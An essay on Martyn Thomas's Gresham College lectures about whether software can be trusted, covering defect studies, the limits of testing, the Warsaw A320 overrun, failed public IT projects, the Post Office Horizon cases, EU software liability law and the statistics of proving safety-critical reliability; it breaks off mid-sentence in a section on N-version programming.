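# Martyn Thomas's Gresham College lectures on whether computers and software can be trusted

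## The lectures and their evidence that most software is faulty

Martyn Thomas, born in Salisbury in 1948, is a British software engineer. He studied biochemistry at University College London, found in his final year that he preferred working with the college's computer, and stayed on to trace the causes of its frequent crashes. In 1983 he and David Bean founded Praxis, a software house in Bath that became known for *formal methods*, which specify and analyse software in mathematical notation so that engineers can prove properties of it. Archives of IT's long interview *Martyn Thomas CBE* (2018) covers what followed. The founders sold Praxis in 1992 to the accountants Touche Ross, later part of Deloitte, where Thomas became a partner. Deloitte then told him to close the division that built safety-critical systems, whose failure could injure or kill people. He persuaded the firm to let him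 sell the division to the engineering company Altran instead, on the condition that he not join his old colleagues there, and left in 1997. He also served as an expert witness in large lawsuits over failed computer projects. He says he has admired his old colleagues' work "from afar" since the sale, but he is hardly a neutral judge of it, because he founded the company whose methods he recommends.

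Gresham College has offered free public lectures in London since Tudor times, under the will of the financier Sir Thomas Gresham. In 2015 the Worshipful Company of Information Technologists, a City of London livery company, sponsored the college's first chair in computing, and Thomas won the post. He gave 19 lectures between 20 October 2015 and 12 June 2018, on subjects including the history of computing, failed public projects, driverless cars, Bitcoin, online voting and cyberwar. In the last lecture, *Computers and the Future*, Thomas (2018) drew one numbered lesson from each of the previous 18. The first, G1, is to trust software-based systems only when you have good evidence. His diagnosis, G2, is that hardware development has become professional engineering while software remains a craft industry. His remedy, G11, is mathematically formal development, which he says is practical and can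 even be cheaper.

### How many faults, and when

A *fault* (also called a defect or bug) is a mistake in a program or its design that can make the system fail under certain conditions. A *failure* occurs when the system does not do what it was meant to do. A program may contain a fault for years without failing if those conditions never arise. *Defect density* is the number of faults per thousand lines of code (KLoC).

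Programmers introduce far more faults than reach their customers, and the studies cited in the opening lecture, *Should We Trust Computers?* (Thomas, 2015), count faults at different stages. Watts Humphrey of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University measured them at the earliest stage, when developers introduce them. He analysed more than 8,000 programs by 810 industrial developers and found that the average developer introduced a fault in every 9 lines, or about 110 per thousand. The best 1% still introduced one in every 100 lines.

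Two other authors gave figures for the faults left at delivery. Steve McConnell, in his handbook *Code Complete*, put the industry average at about 15 to 50 faults per thousand delivered lines. Capers Jones, an American consultant, had a more favourable sample, in which the most quality-conscious companies delivered about 1 fault per thousand lines and the others over 7. If McConnell's range and Humphrey's average described the same programmers, the industry would be removing between 55% and 86% of its faults before delivery. That estimate is rough because they describe different programmers and because, as Thomas warned, authors differ over what counts as a fault or even a line.

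Andy German's study bears most directly on safety. German, a software engineer at the defence company QinetiQ, worked on military aircraft systems at the Ministry of Defence's Boscombe Down site. He applied static analysis, which examines the program text without running it, to the software of an American military aircraft. The systems ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines and included automatic flight control, engine control, fuel management and anti-skid brakes. Their developers had followed DO-178A, then the civil aviation standard, because the aircraft had to be certified to fly in civil airspace. German counted "anomalies", a looser term than faults, and Thomas did not insist on a precise definition. His point was that even code written to an aviation standard contained many of them.

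*Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (Marshall, Christie and colleagues, 2021), which Thomas co-wrote, gives figures that may well come from the same aircraft, though it names the standard as DO-178B, the successor to DO-178A. The Ministry of Defence had paid for a retrospective analysis of the software in the Hercules C-130J transport. The analysis found around 23 flaws per thousand lines. About 1.4 of these, or roughly one in sixteen, were safety-critical, meaning that they could have contributed to injury, death or environmental damage. The other studies do not give this ratio, which is a better indication of danger than the total number of flaws.

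Thomas calculated that Microsoft Windows, reportedly 50 million lines long, would contain 50,000 faults at one fault per thousand lines. McConnell's range would put the total at 750,000 to 2.5 million, though Thomas acknowledged that Microsoft had done better than most since it stopped work to retrain its programmers. He also showed estimates that a typical new car contained 100 million lines of code.

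These sums count faults, and the number of faults in a program does not determine how often it fails. Marshall and colleagues point out that users may meet one bug often and another never in the lifetime of the system, so two programs with the same defect density can fail at very different rates. Defect density therefore cannot show how likely a car's brakes are to fail. It does show that a large program will contain many faults, which is enough to support G1 because it removes any reason to assume that a program is sound.

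The figures were also ageing when Thomas used them. Jones published in 2000, McConnell in 2004 and Humphrey in 2009. In 2021 Marshall and colleagues still used figures of the same order. They call 10 errors per thousand lines good and 1 per thousand "rarely if ever achieved", which is hard to reconcile with Jones's figures for careful companies.

More recent evidence comes from security, where a *vulnerability* is a fault that an attacker can exploit. Functional tests tend to miss such faults, because the program works normally until someone attacks it. Humphrey described an audit that found one functional defect and 16 security defects in a program that had supported a website for over two years. Public catalogues of vulnerabilities now grow by tens of thousands of entries a year, though as far as anyone knows attackers exploit only a small minority of them. The number of entries depends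 on how hard people look as well as on how bad the software is, and it cannot be converted into faults per line, because nobody knows how many lines they searched. But to the extent that better tools are finding old faults, existing programs must have contained many faults that years of testing and use had missed.

### A million tests of one line

Thomas complained that most developers think it reasonable to rely on testing to show that software is fit for its purpose, and that people blame crashes on too little testing. He gave the example of a program that calculates 1/(*a* − *b*) for two whole numbers. It could pass a million tests with different numbers, but if *a* then happened to equal *b*, it would try to divide by zero and might crash.

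If *a* and *b* are independent random 32-bit integers, each with 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values, the chance that they are equal in any one test is 1 in 2³². Over a million tests, the chance of triggering the crash at least once is about 10⁶/2³², or 0.02%. A tester would need about 3 billion runs for an even chance of seeing it. Testing this one line with every pair of values would take 2⁶⁴ runs, or about 585 years at a billion runs a second.

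A competent tester would try equal values first on this line, because anyone who reads it can see that they are the dangerous ones. In a program with hundreds of variables and thousands of calculations, however, two values may become equal only after a long chain of events that no tester has imagined. Thomas gave a current example. In July 2015 researchers reported a divide-by-zero fault in Android's video software that let anyone crash an estimated 90% of Android phones by sending a particular video file in a message. He wanted engineers to analyse the program text rather than rely on testing, since a proof covers all values at once. He pointed to SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada whose tools can show either that such a division never happens or where it could. He still wanted engineers to test, and in the Archives of IT interview he describes tests as a safety net.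 He says that an error found there should come as a shock, because it means something went wrong earlier in the process.

Thomas overstated the limits of testing in one place. He said correctly that a million successful runs give no evidence that a program could not fail, but added that such tests reveal "nothing of value" about the probability that it will fail in future. He partly qualified this second claim in a footnote. If the tests are truly random and represent the way people will use the software, an engineer can calculate a failure probability. Thomas thought the result would rarely be practical or adequate, and the software must be tested again if it or its use changes.

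The footnote is more accurate. If real users also supplied random 32-bit numbers, a million clean runs would be fair evidence that the program fails less than once in some hundreds of thousands of uses. That is useful to know about a word processor, but it offers little assurance about a flight control system. The evidence also depends heavily on the assumption that real inputs are random. If *a* and *b* both start at zero whenever a customer switches the machine on, the program will crash on its first day, whatever happened in the million random tests.

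### Damage already done

Thomas used several well-known cases to show that faults of this kind have consequences. The most serious was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that massively overdosed six people. Thomas cited a detailed analysis of the accidents by Nancy Leveson, an American professor who studies system safety, to show that software faults have killed people.

In 2003 the Slammer worm, a self-spreading program, infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and caused over $1 billion of damage. It exploited a *buffer overflow* in a widely installed database product, a fault that lets attackers overwrite a program with their own instructions. Thomas blamed the choice of programming language, rather than the programmer who made the mistake or the users who had not installed the patch. He said that no language meant for important software should make such an attack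 possible, yet most programmers choose languages that make it easy.

In 2015 researchers showed that they could disable or control a Chrysler car over a mobile phone network, and the company recalled 1.4 million vehicles, although nobody had attacked a customer this way. Thomas took the demonstration as a warning that engineering certification must become far stricter before anyone licenses driverless cars for public roads.

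The Year 2000 problem, or Millennium Bug, is weaker evidence than Slammer or the Therac-25, because a disaster that repairs prevented looks much the same afterwards as one that was never going to happen. Many older programs stored the year as two digits and so risked confusing 2000 with 1900. Organisations around the world spent billions of dollars on repairs, the date passed without calamity, and many people concluded that the money had been wasted. Thomas calls this a myth and describes the episode as a near miss, in which only an enormous international effort averted widespread failures. He concluded that we should avoid making many systems depend on a single point of failure, such as satellite positioning, and should treat spare capacity as a valuable investment. He had led the Year 2000 services of Deloitte's consulting group, so he knew the repairs first-hand but also had a stake in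 their reputation.

### Who has to prove what

Thomas concluded that anyone who supplies software on which others depend must show that it is fit for use, rather than leave users to discover that it isn't. In the Archives of IT interview, he argues that companies which build software in ways known to be unsafe should bear at least some of the liability for what follows, and he cites his own company, Praxis, as proof that a supplier can accept such terms. Praxis gave Britain's air traffic service a ten-year warranty on its CDIS information system, promising to repair free of charge any serious defect in how it implemented the agreed specification. He recalls only one claim under the warranty, and says the customer kept asking for training in how to restart the system because it had not failed and the operators had forgotten how. This is a founder's recollection of one contract, but it shows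 how a supplier could accept the duty.

English criminal law, by contrast, presumes that computers work correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 once required anyone who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any malfunction had not affected the record. Christie (2023), in *The Law Commission and section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence*, traces the section's repeal to a 1995 consultation paper in which the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, provisionally proposed repeal without replacement. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, and the courts have since applied an older common-law presumption about machines to computers.

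The Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in the same year. Elkington (2024) counts over 900 people convicted of theft and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of its data. Defendants could in theory have rebutted the presumption, and the threshold was low. But as Marshall and colleagues explain, someone outside the system cannot know how it fails, and judges tend to reject a general request for its records as a fishing expedition. Fujitsu kept a log of known errors in Horizon, but the Post Office's solicitors questioned whether it existed and its barrister called it a "complete red herring". The Post Office disclosed the log only in 2018, during a civil case brought by more than 550 claimants. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that the system had been unreliable. The prosecutions had rested on the same mistake as the million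 tests, because the Post Office treated the lack of known failures as evidence that there were no bugs.

In August 2020 Alex Chalk, a junior justice minister, asked for proposals for change, according to *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence requested by the Ministry* (2020), a notice from London's Institute of Advanced Legal Studies. Thomas wrote the resulting paper with Marshall and seven others, and they submitted it that November. It calls the presumption unsafe and recommends two-stage disclosure, so that a defendant would no longer have to name the specific fault before seeing the records that might reveal it.

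Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice's call for evidence, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), ran from January to April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, tried to revive section 69 through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill, but withdrew it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In March she proposed a milder clause, which would have abolished the presumption but allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

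The practical objection is that computers are everywhere, so a duty to prove each one sound could clog the courts. In the Parallel Parliament record, Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the convicted sub-postmasters, answered this objection using a list the minister had sent him. He said that France, Germany and India all demand more proof of digital evidence, and their criminal courts still function. After meeting the minister, he believed she would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, and Chakrabarti withdrew this clause as well. The bill became law on 8 May as the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026*.

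A week earlier, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* had included an item on hearsay and direct evidence from the same computer, under Part 20 of the rules. The item aimed only to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admissibility. The committee's next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October. They amend nothing between Part 18 and Part 24, so Part 20 is unchanged and a criminal court in England still starts by presuming that the computer was right.

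## The Warsaw air accident, failed projects and the market for bad software

The studies of defect density counted mistakes in program text, but in his third lecture, *How Can Software Be So Hard?* (Thomas, 2016), Thomas turned to mistakes people make earlier, when they decide what a program should do. He attributed most of the difficulty to complexity, which he said builds up in software for two reasons. Engineers put a system's complexity in software, usually rightly, because special-purpose hardware is expensive. People also keep adding features, because adding one more to a specification is easy and the consequences only appear later.

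Thomas's small example, borrowed from the software engineer Michael Jackson, was central locking in a car. The doors should lock while the car is moving, keep thieves out, and unlock by themselves after an accident so that people can escape. Each requirement is sensible, but someone has to define an accident. Thieves found that a well-placed kick to the bumper of a locked car could trigger the airbags and open the doors.

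### Nine seconds at Warsaw

Thomas's more serious example was Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 that ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw on 14 September 1993. Two of the 70 people on board died.

An airliner has three ways to slow down after landing. Its *spoilers*, panels on top of the wings, rise to destroy the wings' lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels. *Reverse thrust* deflects the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Using spoilers or reverse thrust in the air could cause a crash, so the designers locked both until sensors showed that the aircraft had landed. The conditions appear in the official Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), which the University of Bielefeld (1996) transcribed:

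- The spoilers needed either compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gears, which took at least 6.3 tonnes on each, or wheels turning at more than 72 knots on both.
- Reverse thrust needed compressed shock absorbers on both main landing gears, whatever the wheel speed.
- The wheel brakes normally needed the wheels on both sides to reach 80% of a reference speed that a computer calculated.

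The crew could not override the locks on the spoilers and reverse thrust.

Controllers had warned the crew of windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots flew about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. The wind then shifted behind them. They crossed the start of the runway even faster and touched down with a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot had lowered the right wing to counter a crosswind, so the right wheels touched first.

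| Seconds after first contact | Distance along runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right main wheels touch |
| 4 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Crew select full reverse thrust, without effect |
| 9 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left main wheels touch and the locks release |
| 11 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully up |
| 14 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Full reverse thrust |
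| 31 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | Aircraft leaves the runway |

The pilot also tried the wheel brakes as soon as the right wheels touched, but they did not work, and he asked his colleague to help. The brakes began to work only about four seconds after the left wheels came down. During the nine-second delay the aircraft covered 755 metres, more than a quarter of the runway. It hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the end of the runway and caught fire. The pilot in the right-hand seat, a training captain who was checking his colleague's return to work after illness, died in the crash. Smoke overcame a passenger who did not get out, according to the University of Bielefeld's summary.

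A rule that protected the aircraft in flight had endangered it on the ground. Nothing in the official findings suggests a programming mistake, since the systems followed the logic their designers had chosen. Neither counting faults per thousand lines of code nor proving that the program matched its specification would have revealed the danger.

In a footnote, Thomas called his summary of the accident "incomplete and inaccurate". He attributed the delay in braking to the banked landing, which put almost all the weight on one set of wheels, but that explains only part of the delay. In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, Clive Leyman (1996), an engineer with past connections to Airbus, reconstructed the landing from the official data and some estimates of his own. He calculated that the aircraft was going so fast when its nose wheel touched down that the wings still carried about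 49.5 of its 59 tonnes. That left roughly 9 tonnes on the wheels, but the two shock absorbers needed a combined 12.6 tonnes. Even with its wings level, the aircraft would have had no brakes for about four seconds.

Leyman also estimated what would have prevented the overrun. The aircraft needed about 3,160 metres to stop but had only 2,830. If the locks had released when one main gear and the nose wheel touched, as on the Airbus A330 and A340, it would have stopped in 2,745 metres with everything else unchanged. (His text gives 2,510 metres, but his table shows that this figure also assumes better grip on the runway.) If the crew had kept to the speed and tailwind limits in Lufthansa's manual and landed level, it would have stopped in 2,225 metres. If the tyres had gripped instead of sliding on a film of water, it would have needed about 2,350 metres.

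The Polish investigators concluded that the crew's incorrect decisions and actions caused the accident, and noted that the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. They added that the aircraft's design had limited the use of the brakes, and that the manual had too little information about how extra speed lengthens a landing. Thomas's brief explanation leaves out the crew's role, and the accident is weak evidence if he meant that software alone caused it.

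His narrower point, that the requirements conflicted and someone had to choose between them, holds up well. Leyman worked out that the braking logic could cope with speeds up to 23 knots above normal, while Lufthansa allowed its pilots 20, which left a margin too small for gusty weather. Leyman understood from informal contacts that Airbus later changed the logic to reduce some of the lift immediately on touchdown. Detecting whether an aircraft has landed is still difficult. Airbus has described an incident in which the left wheels bounced and two engine computers checked whether the aircraft was on the ground at slightly different moments, which left one engine's reverser deployed.

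### How projects go wrong

Thomas listed five main reasons software projects fail: the requirements are ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory; the time or budget is underestimated; changes are managed badly; the managers or engineers are incompetent; and complexity makes the other problems worse.

He thought disputes about changes were often central to the trouble. In the change logs of several failed projects, he found that few changes involved anything unknown or unforeseen when the project began. Better analysis of the requirements could usually have avoided them. But this evidence comes only from failures, many of which Thomas saw because he was an expert witness. Successful projects may have similar logs, and most changes look foreseeable afterwards.

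A late project has no easy way to recover. Fred Brooks observed in his 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding people makes it later, because new staff need training. Managers often cut testing instead. Thomas quoted a Pentagon memorandum on the F-35 fighter's software that called the official schedule unrealistic and reported that the programme was considering cutting its planned weapons tests by two-thirds.

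The London Ambulance Service's dispatch system combined most of these failures. *Computers, People and the Real World* (Thomas, 2016) described the project, drawing on the public inquiry's report. The service wanted computers to take emergency calls, track ambulances and choose which one to send. It signed the main contract in August 1991 and expected the whole system to be working by 8 January 1992. The winning consortium bid £937,463, about £700,000 less than its nearest rival, and priced the dispatch software at only £35,000. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone had asked why the bid was so low. Thomas concluded that the bidder who least understands a requirement is likely to put in the lowest bid.

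The service missed the January date and switched to full computer dispatch on 26 October 1992, with unfinished software, partly trained staff and no paper backup. As the morning got busier, wrong information about the ambulances' positions led the system to send several to one incident or to overlook the nearest. That left fewer ambulances free, so patients waited longer and callers rang again. Warning messages scrolled off the screens before staff could deal with them. Some people claimed 20 to 30 patients had died because of the delays, but inquests did not confirm this.

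The service returned to a partly manual system the next day. On 4 November that system locked up too, because a programming error made the software keep reserving memory without releasing it. The backup server didn't help because nobody had designed it to work with the partly manual system. A better programmer might have prevented this second breakdown, but was unlikely to have prevented the first. In *Disaster in London*, Dalcher also gives a major role to the prevailing culture and the financial climate.

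The NHS National Programme for IT, which began in 2002, also had an impossible timetable and was far larger. According to Thomas, a briefing for the prime minister, Tony Blair, said that most of the functions would be in use within three years. Officials then let the contracts before they had worked out any detailed requirements. By 2008 clinicians, computing experts, social scientists and politicians had all raised concerns about the programme, which *How a Sociotechnical approach can help NPfIT deliver better NHS patient care* (Peltu, Eason and Clegg, 2008) called the largest civilian IT project in the world.

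The results often did not fit how hospitals work. To protect privacy, the programme told doctors to log out whenever a colleague needed to see a patient's record. The colleague then had to log in and find the patient again, which took many seconds at best. Teams treating emergencies shared their logins instead, and faced threats of disciplinary action for it. Some suppliers brought in American hospital systems built largely around billing, although the health service does not charge its patients.

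Thomas concluded from these two cases that there is no such thing as an "IT Project". An organisation is really changing how its people work, and redesigning that work and training staff often costs more than the computer system. Budgets tend to underestimate this cost or leave it out. He also wanted front-line staff to help with the design, because they know things that nobody has written down. When Britain's air traffic service looked into replacing the paper strips that controllers used to track flights, it discovered that controllers also signalled to each other by how they placed the strips in their holders, and that different shifts used different signals.

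*Agile* methods seem to offer a way to learn such things early, because developers deliver working software in short stages and users comment on each one. Thomas thought they could be very successful when a team was building something much like its earlier systems, as with many websites. They fail when the team discovers late that its basic design cannot support a function the users need. He also thought them generally poor at producing evidence of safety, security or reliability, which are properties of the whole system. His own examples support this view. A short trial on one ward would probably have exposed the NHS login problem, but early trials with pilots could easily have missed the conflict at Warsaw, which arose only when high speed, a tailwind and a flooded runway combined.

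### Why bad software sells

Thomas saw these failures as part of a long pattern of three software crises, which he described in *A Very Brief History of Computing, 1948-2015* (Thomas, 2016). Errors and overruns in mainframe software led NATO to hold expert conferences in 1968 and 1969. In the 1980s, failures in military, real-time and corporate systems encouraged the use of quality standards and, for some critical systems, formal methods. He called the current troubles with cybersecurity, banking systems and cancelled projects the third crisis. He thought the industry had largely ignored the experts, who had diagnosed the problems accurately in the 1960s.

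He took his figures from a 1995 survey of 8,380 projects by Standish Group, an American consultancy. Customers or suppliers cancelled 31.1% of the projects before delivery, and only 16.2% arrived on time, on budget and with the features the customer had asked for. The remaining 52.7% missed at least one of these targets. Standish put the average cost overrun at 189% and the average time overrun at 222%.

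Thomas gave these figures without caveats, although researchers had challenged them a decade earlier. Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* (2006), found the 189% figure much higher than those in comparable surveys, and suspected that Standish's sample leaned towards failed projects. Any measure of overrun also depends on the original estimate, so a competent team with an unrealistically low budget counts as a failure. The survey is reasonable evidence that many projects disappointed their customers in the 1990s, but it is a poor guide to the size of the typical overrun and of little use for judging projects twenty years later.

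Beattie, a practising developer who attended Thomas's lecture, objected to its whole emphasis. In *How Can Software Be So Hard?*, a blog post named after the lecture, he praised the content but thought the question rested partly on a false premise. People take software's successes so much for granted, he wrote, that only the failures stand out. Showing the same colour photograph to a million people within five minutes is easy with software and close to impossible without it. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the industry incompetent, and a late project may still be well worth having. But it does not answer Thomas's complaint about critical systems, because a hospital or an airline can learn little about the product it is buying from software's successes elsewhere.

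Thomas attributed the lack of improvement mainly to economics. Chip makers invest heavily in correct designs because they want to sell millions of identical, reliable chips, while software companies compete to be first with a new product or feature. Under many contracts, suppliers can also profit from poor requirements. Thomas described companies that happily bid against vague and contradictory specifications, then made their money from the "change requests" that followed.

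Teenagers who get rich by writing phone apps are an extreme case. One or two people write a simple app and give it away. Users tolerate the bugs because the app is free. The developers carry no liability, and they have no reputation to lose if the app fails. Thomas called this innovation rather than engineering, and did not object to it where little was at stake.

In his final lecture, Thomas adapted Gresham's Law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good, which is named after the college's founder. His "Gresham's Law of software" holds that bad software drives out good because it is cheaper and quicker to write and so captures the market. This seems to conflict with his claim that better software can also be cheaper. Both can be true only if the savings come later, from avoided repairs, or if someone other than the maker bears the costs of bad software. A company racing to release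 a product would then have little reason to care about those savings or costs.

### Refusing the work and paying for the damage

Thomas asked individual engineers to turn down work they believe cannot succeed. In *How Can Software Be So Hard?*, he said that civil and mechanical engineers refuse such contracts as a matter of professional ethics, and that chartered engineers may be liable for their failures. Software developers like to say yes and hope for the best. Several bidders told the London Ambulance Service that they could meet its impossible timetable. Several major companies thought the NHS programme too risky to bid for, but it went ahead because others took the contracts.

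He therefore wanted manufacturers to bear much of the liability for badly flawed software. *Software manufacturers have little incentive to make products secure* (Hobbs, 2015) excerpts a letter to the *Financial Times* in which he complained that companies taught users not to click on links in emails, even though links are designed to be clicked. In *Cybersecurity* (Thomas, 2016), he compared software makers to locksmiths, and said that a company whose locks were easy to defeat would soon go out of business. By his own account, the software market does not punish bad products in this way, which is the argument for using the law.

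The European Union has now adopted much of what he asked for. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. It covers software inside other products, stand-alone programs, online services and AI systems (Pliauskaite, 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*). An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* adds that claimants gain access to evidence, and that courts may in some cases presume a defect, or its link to the damage, unless the company shows otherwise. English criminal courts, by contrast, presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

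The directive would do little about failed projects, though, because it concerns damage to individual people. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that it does not cover lost money. A patient injured by a defective dispatch system might have a claim under such a law, but a health service that had wasted its budget on the system would still have to rely on its contract.

The new rules will start unevenly because a directive does not apply directly, so each country has to pass its own law. The deadline for that is also 9 December 2026. By August only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had done so, and eight other countries, including Germany, had published bills, according to an updated page, LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025). Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* found no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.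 Business leaders worry that companies will face more lawsuits if countries apply the presumptions differently, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes security duties on manufacturers without anyone having to sue. Since 11 September 2026 they have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and a full notification within 72 hours. They must also file a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*, 2026). These reporting duties make it harder to conceal a dangerous fault, but they do not require the product to be secure. Under the Act as passed, the main requirements for secure design apply only from December 2027.

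In the UK, Thomas's own country, the liability directive binds only Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland must implement it by the same December deadline, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*.

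## A program that ran for a year: how much evidence safety needs

Liability law mostly applies after a product has hurt someone. In *Safety-Critical Systems* (Thomas, 2017), Thomas asked what evidence could show beforehand that a system was safe enough. Suppliers often cite a good record as evidence, so he worked out how much it shows when a program has run for more than a year without failing.

Thomas argued that software can have a failure probability. Some engineers disagree because a faulty program fails every time the same conditions arise, so its failures are not random. Thomas replied that the conditions themselves arise unpredictably, and that nobody knows everything a complex program will do in response to them. Engineers therefore use the *probability of failure per hour* (pfh) for systems that run continuously, such as flight controls. For systems that rarely act, such as the emergency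 shutdown of a reactor, they use the probability of failure on demand.

### What a clean year proves

If a program fails at a constant rate of *r* per hour, its chance of running for *t* hours without failure is exp(−*rt*). At a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours, the chance of a clean run of 10,000 hours (a little over a year) is exp(−1), or 37%. A program with that rate would therefore fail such a test 63% of the time, and one with a higher rate would fail it more often. In this sense, a clean run gives 63% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000 hours. For 99% confidence, exp(−*rt*) has to fall to 0.01, which makes *rt* about 4.6 and *t* about 46,000 hours, or just over five years.

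Thomas also gave 46,000 hours for 99% confidence, but said that 10,000 hours gives only 50%. On this model, 50% takes about 6,900 hours. His 10,000-hour figure fits his claim a few lines later that after a year without failure, you should have only 50% confidence that the program will get through the next year.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derive this result by treating every failure rate as equally likely before the test. After *t*₀ clean hours, each rate gets a weight of *t*₀exp(−*rt*₀), because a high rate would probably have caused a failure by then. Multiplying this by exp(−*rt*), the chance of surviving another *t* hours, and adding up over all rates gives

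*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

If *t* equals *t*₀, the answer is one half. The same assumption gives 63% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 hours. The two figures are compatible because a program can meet that target and still fail next year. On this formula, 99% confidence in another year without failure would require 99 failure-free years first.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that their starting assumption is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. In his final lecture, Thomas went too far by treating 50% as the best anyone could hope for. But prior knowledge helps little unless it is already very good. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer tests a program for only a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million. The engineer must have put that chance at about 46% before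 the test, because a thousand hours without failure adds only about four percentage points.

Thomas said all these calculations depend on three conditions. Future use must match the use during the test, someone must have detected and recorded every dangerous failure, and the software must not have changed. If it had changed, he wanted engineers to disregard the earlier evidence unless they could prove that the change did not affect the failure rate. He thought that most arguments for reusing old software in safety-critical systems failed all three conditions, and that customers and regulators accepted such arguments far too often.

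Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object to the assumption of a constant failure rate. They imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run without failure for 35,040 hours by 28 February 2020. The formula would then give 97% confidence in a failure rate below one in 10,000 hours, and the program would fail the next day. Thomas could reply that a leap day breaks his condition about matching use, but an engineer who doesn't know that the date matters can't know that the condition is broken. The objection weakens any precise figure drawn from failure-free running and makes Thomas's distrust of such records look more reasonable.

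### From a reactor to an airliner

The running time needed grows in proportion to the target. The table assumes no failures at all and that all three conditions hold.

| Target | Clean running for 99% confidence | Time on one machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 demands (Sizewell B reactor) | about 4,600 demands | depends on the length of each test |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 46,000 hours | 5 years |
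| 1 in 100,000 hours | 460,000 hours | 53 years |
| 1 in a billion hours (aircraft) | 4.6 billion hours | about 500,000 years |

Thomas quotes a rough derivation of the aviation target. It assumes 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, then each kind of failure must happen less than about once in a billion hours for none to be expected in the life of the fleet. The target is sensible, but no manufacturer can show by testing that an aircraft meets it before the aircraft enters service.

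The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Suffolk had a much easier target, and Thomas thought it was feasible to show that the software met it. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a test for a reactor protection system with the same target. The owner had a simulator that could produce realistic sequences of sensor readings, each requiring a safe shutdown. The plan was to run 5,000 of these without a failure, more than the 4,603 needed.

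They also consider what should happen if the software fails and the engineers fix it. Repeating the same test would be too lenient, because even a bad system would eventually pass with enough attempts. If the failure came on the 1,000th demand, they would require 5,635 demands without a failure after the repair. This still assumes that the repair adds no serious new fault.

The target could be modest because the reactor had other defences, including a simple backup system that used no software. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing other systems this way too, where possible, so that their software does not need to be ultra-reliable. This is harder in an aircraft, which cannot simply shut down in flight.

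### Standards and spare versions

Since nobody can test for a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, the main standards prescribe how to develop the software instead. DO-178 covers aircraft software, and IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in many other industries. Both sort software into levels according to how much depends on it, and require stricter methods at higher levels. For continuously running systems, the lowest of IEC 61508's four levels corresponds to one dangerous failure every 100,000 to 1 million hours, and the highest to one every 100 million to 1 billion hours.

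Thomas thought these levels had little evidence to support them. Apart from mathematical proof, which the standards allowed but did not require, he saw at best a weak link between the methods developers use and how often their software fails. German's study of military aircraft software had found no clear difference in defects between the highest level and lower ones. Some of the required tests are expensive, and Thomas doubted they were the best use of a safety budget. He also thought the standards dealt poorly with security, even though an attacker can also cause a dangerous failure.

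Thomas argued that nobody could show by testing that software had reached even the lowest level of IEC 61508, let alone that each higher level was ten times safer. This is too pessimistic for the lowest level. One hundred identical machines could accumulate 460,000 hours in a little over six months, which is enough for that level's most lenient limit if the three conditions hold. Daniels and Tudor would not accept the result, because many short runs can miss a fault that appears only after a long one, such as a counter overflow. His argument is much stronger for the higher levels. DO-178C, the current version of the aviation software standard, states that its levels do not imply failure rates.

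Another approach, *N-version programming*, has several teams write the same program independently, so that one version can cover for another's mistakes. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a billion. Thomas repeated the claim that a voting system could therefore turn three such programs into one that fails once in a billion. This works only if one correct version is enough, as when any of three shutdown programs can stop a reactor. A majority vote goes wrong whenever two versions fail. With independent failures, the chance of that is

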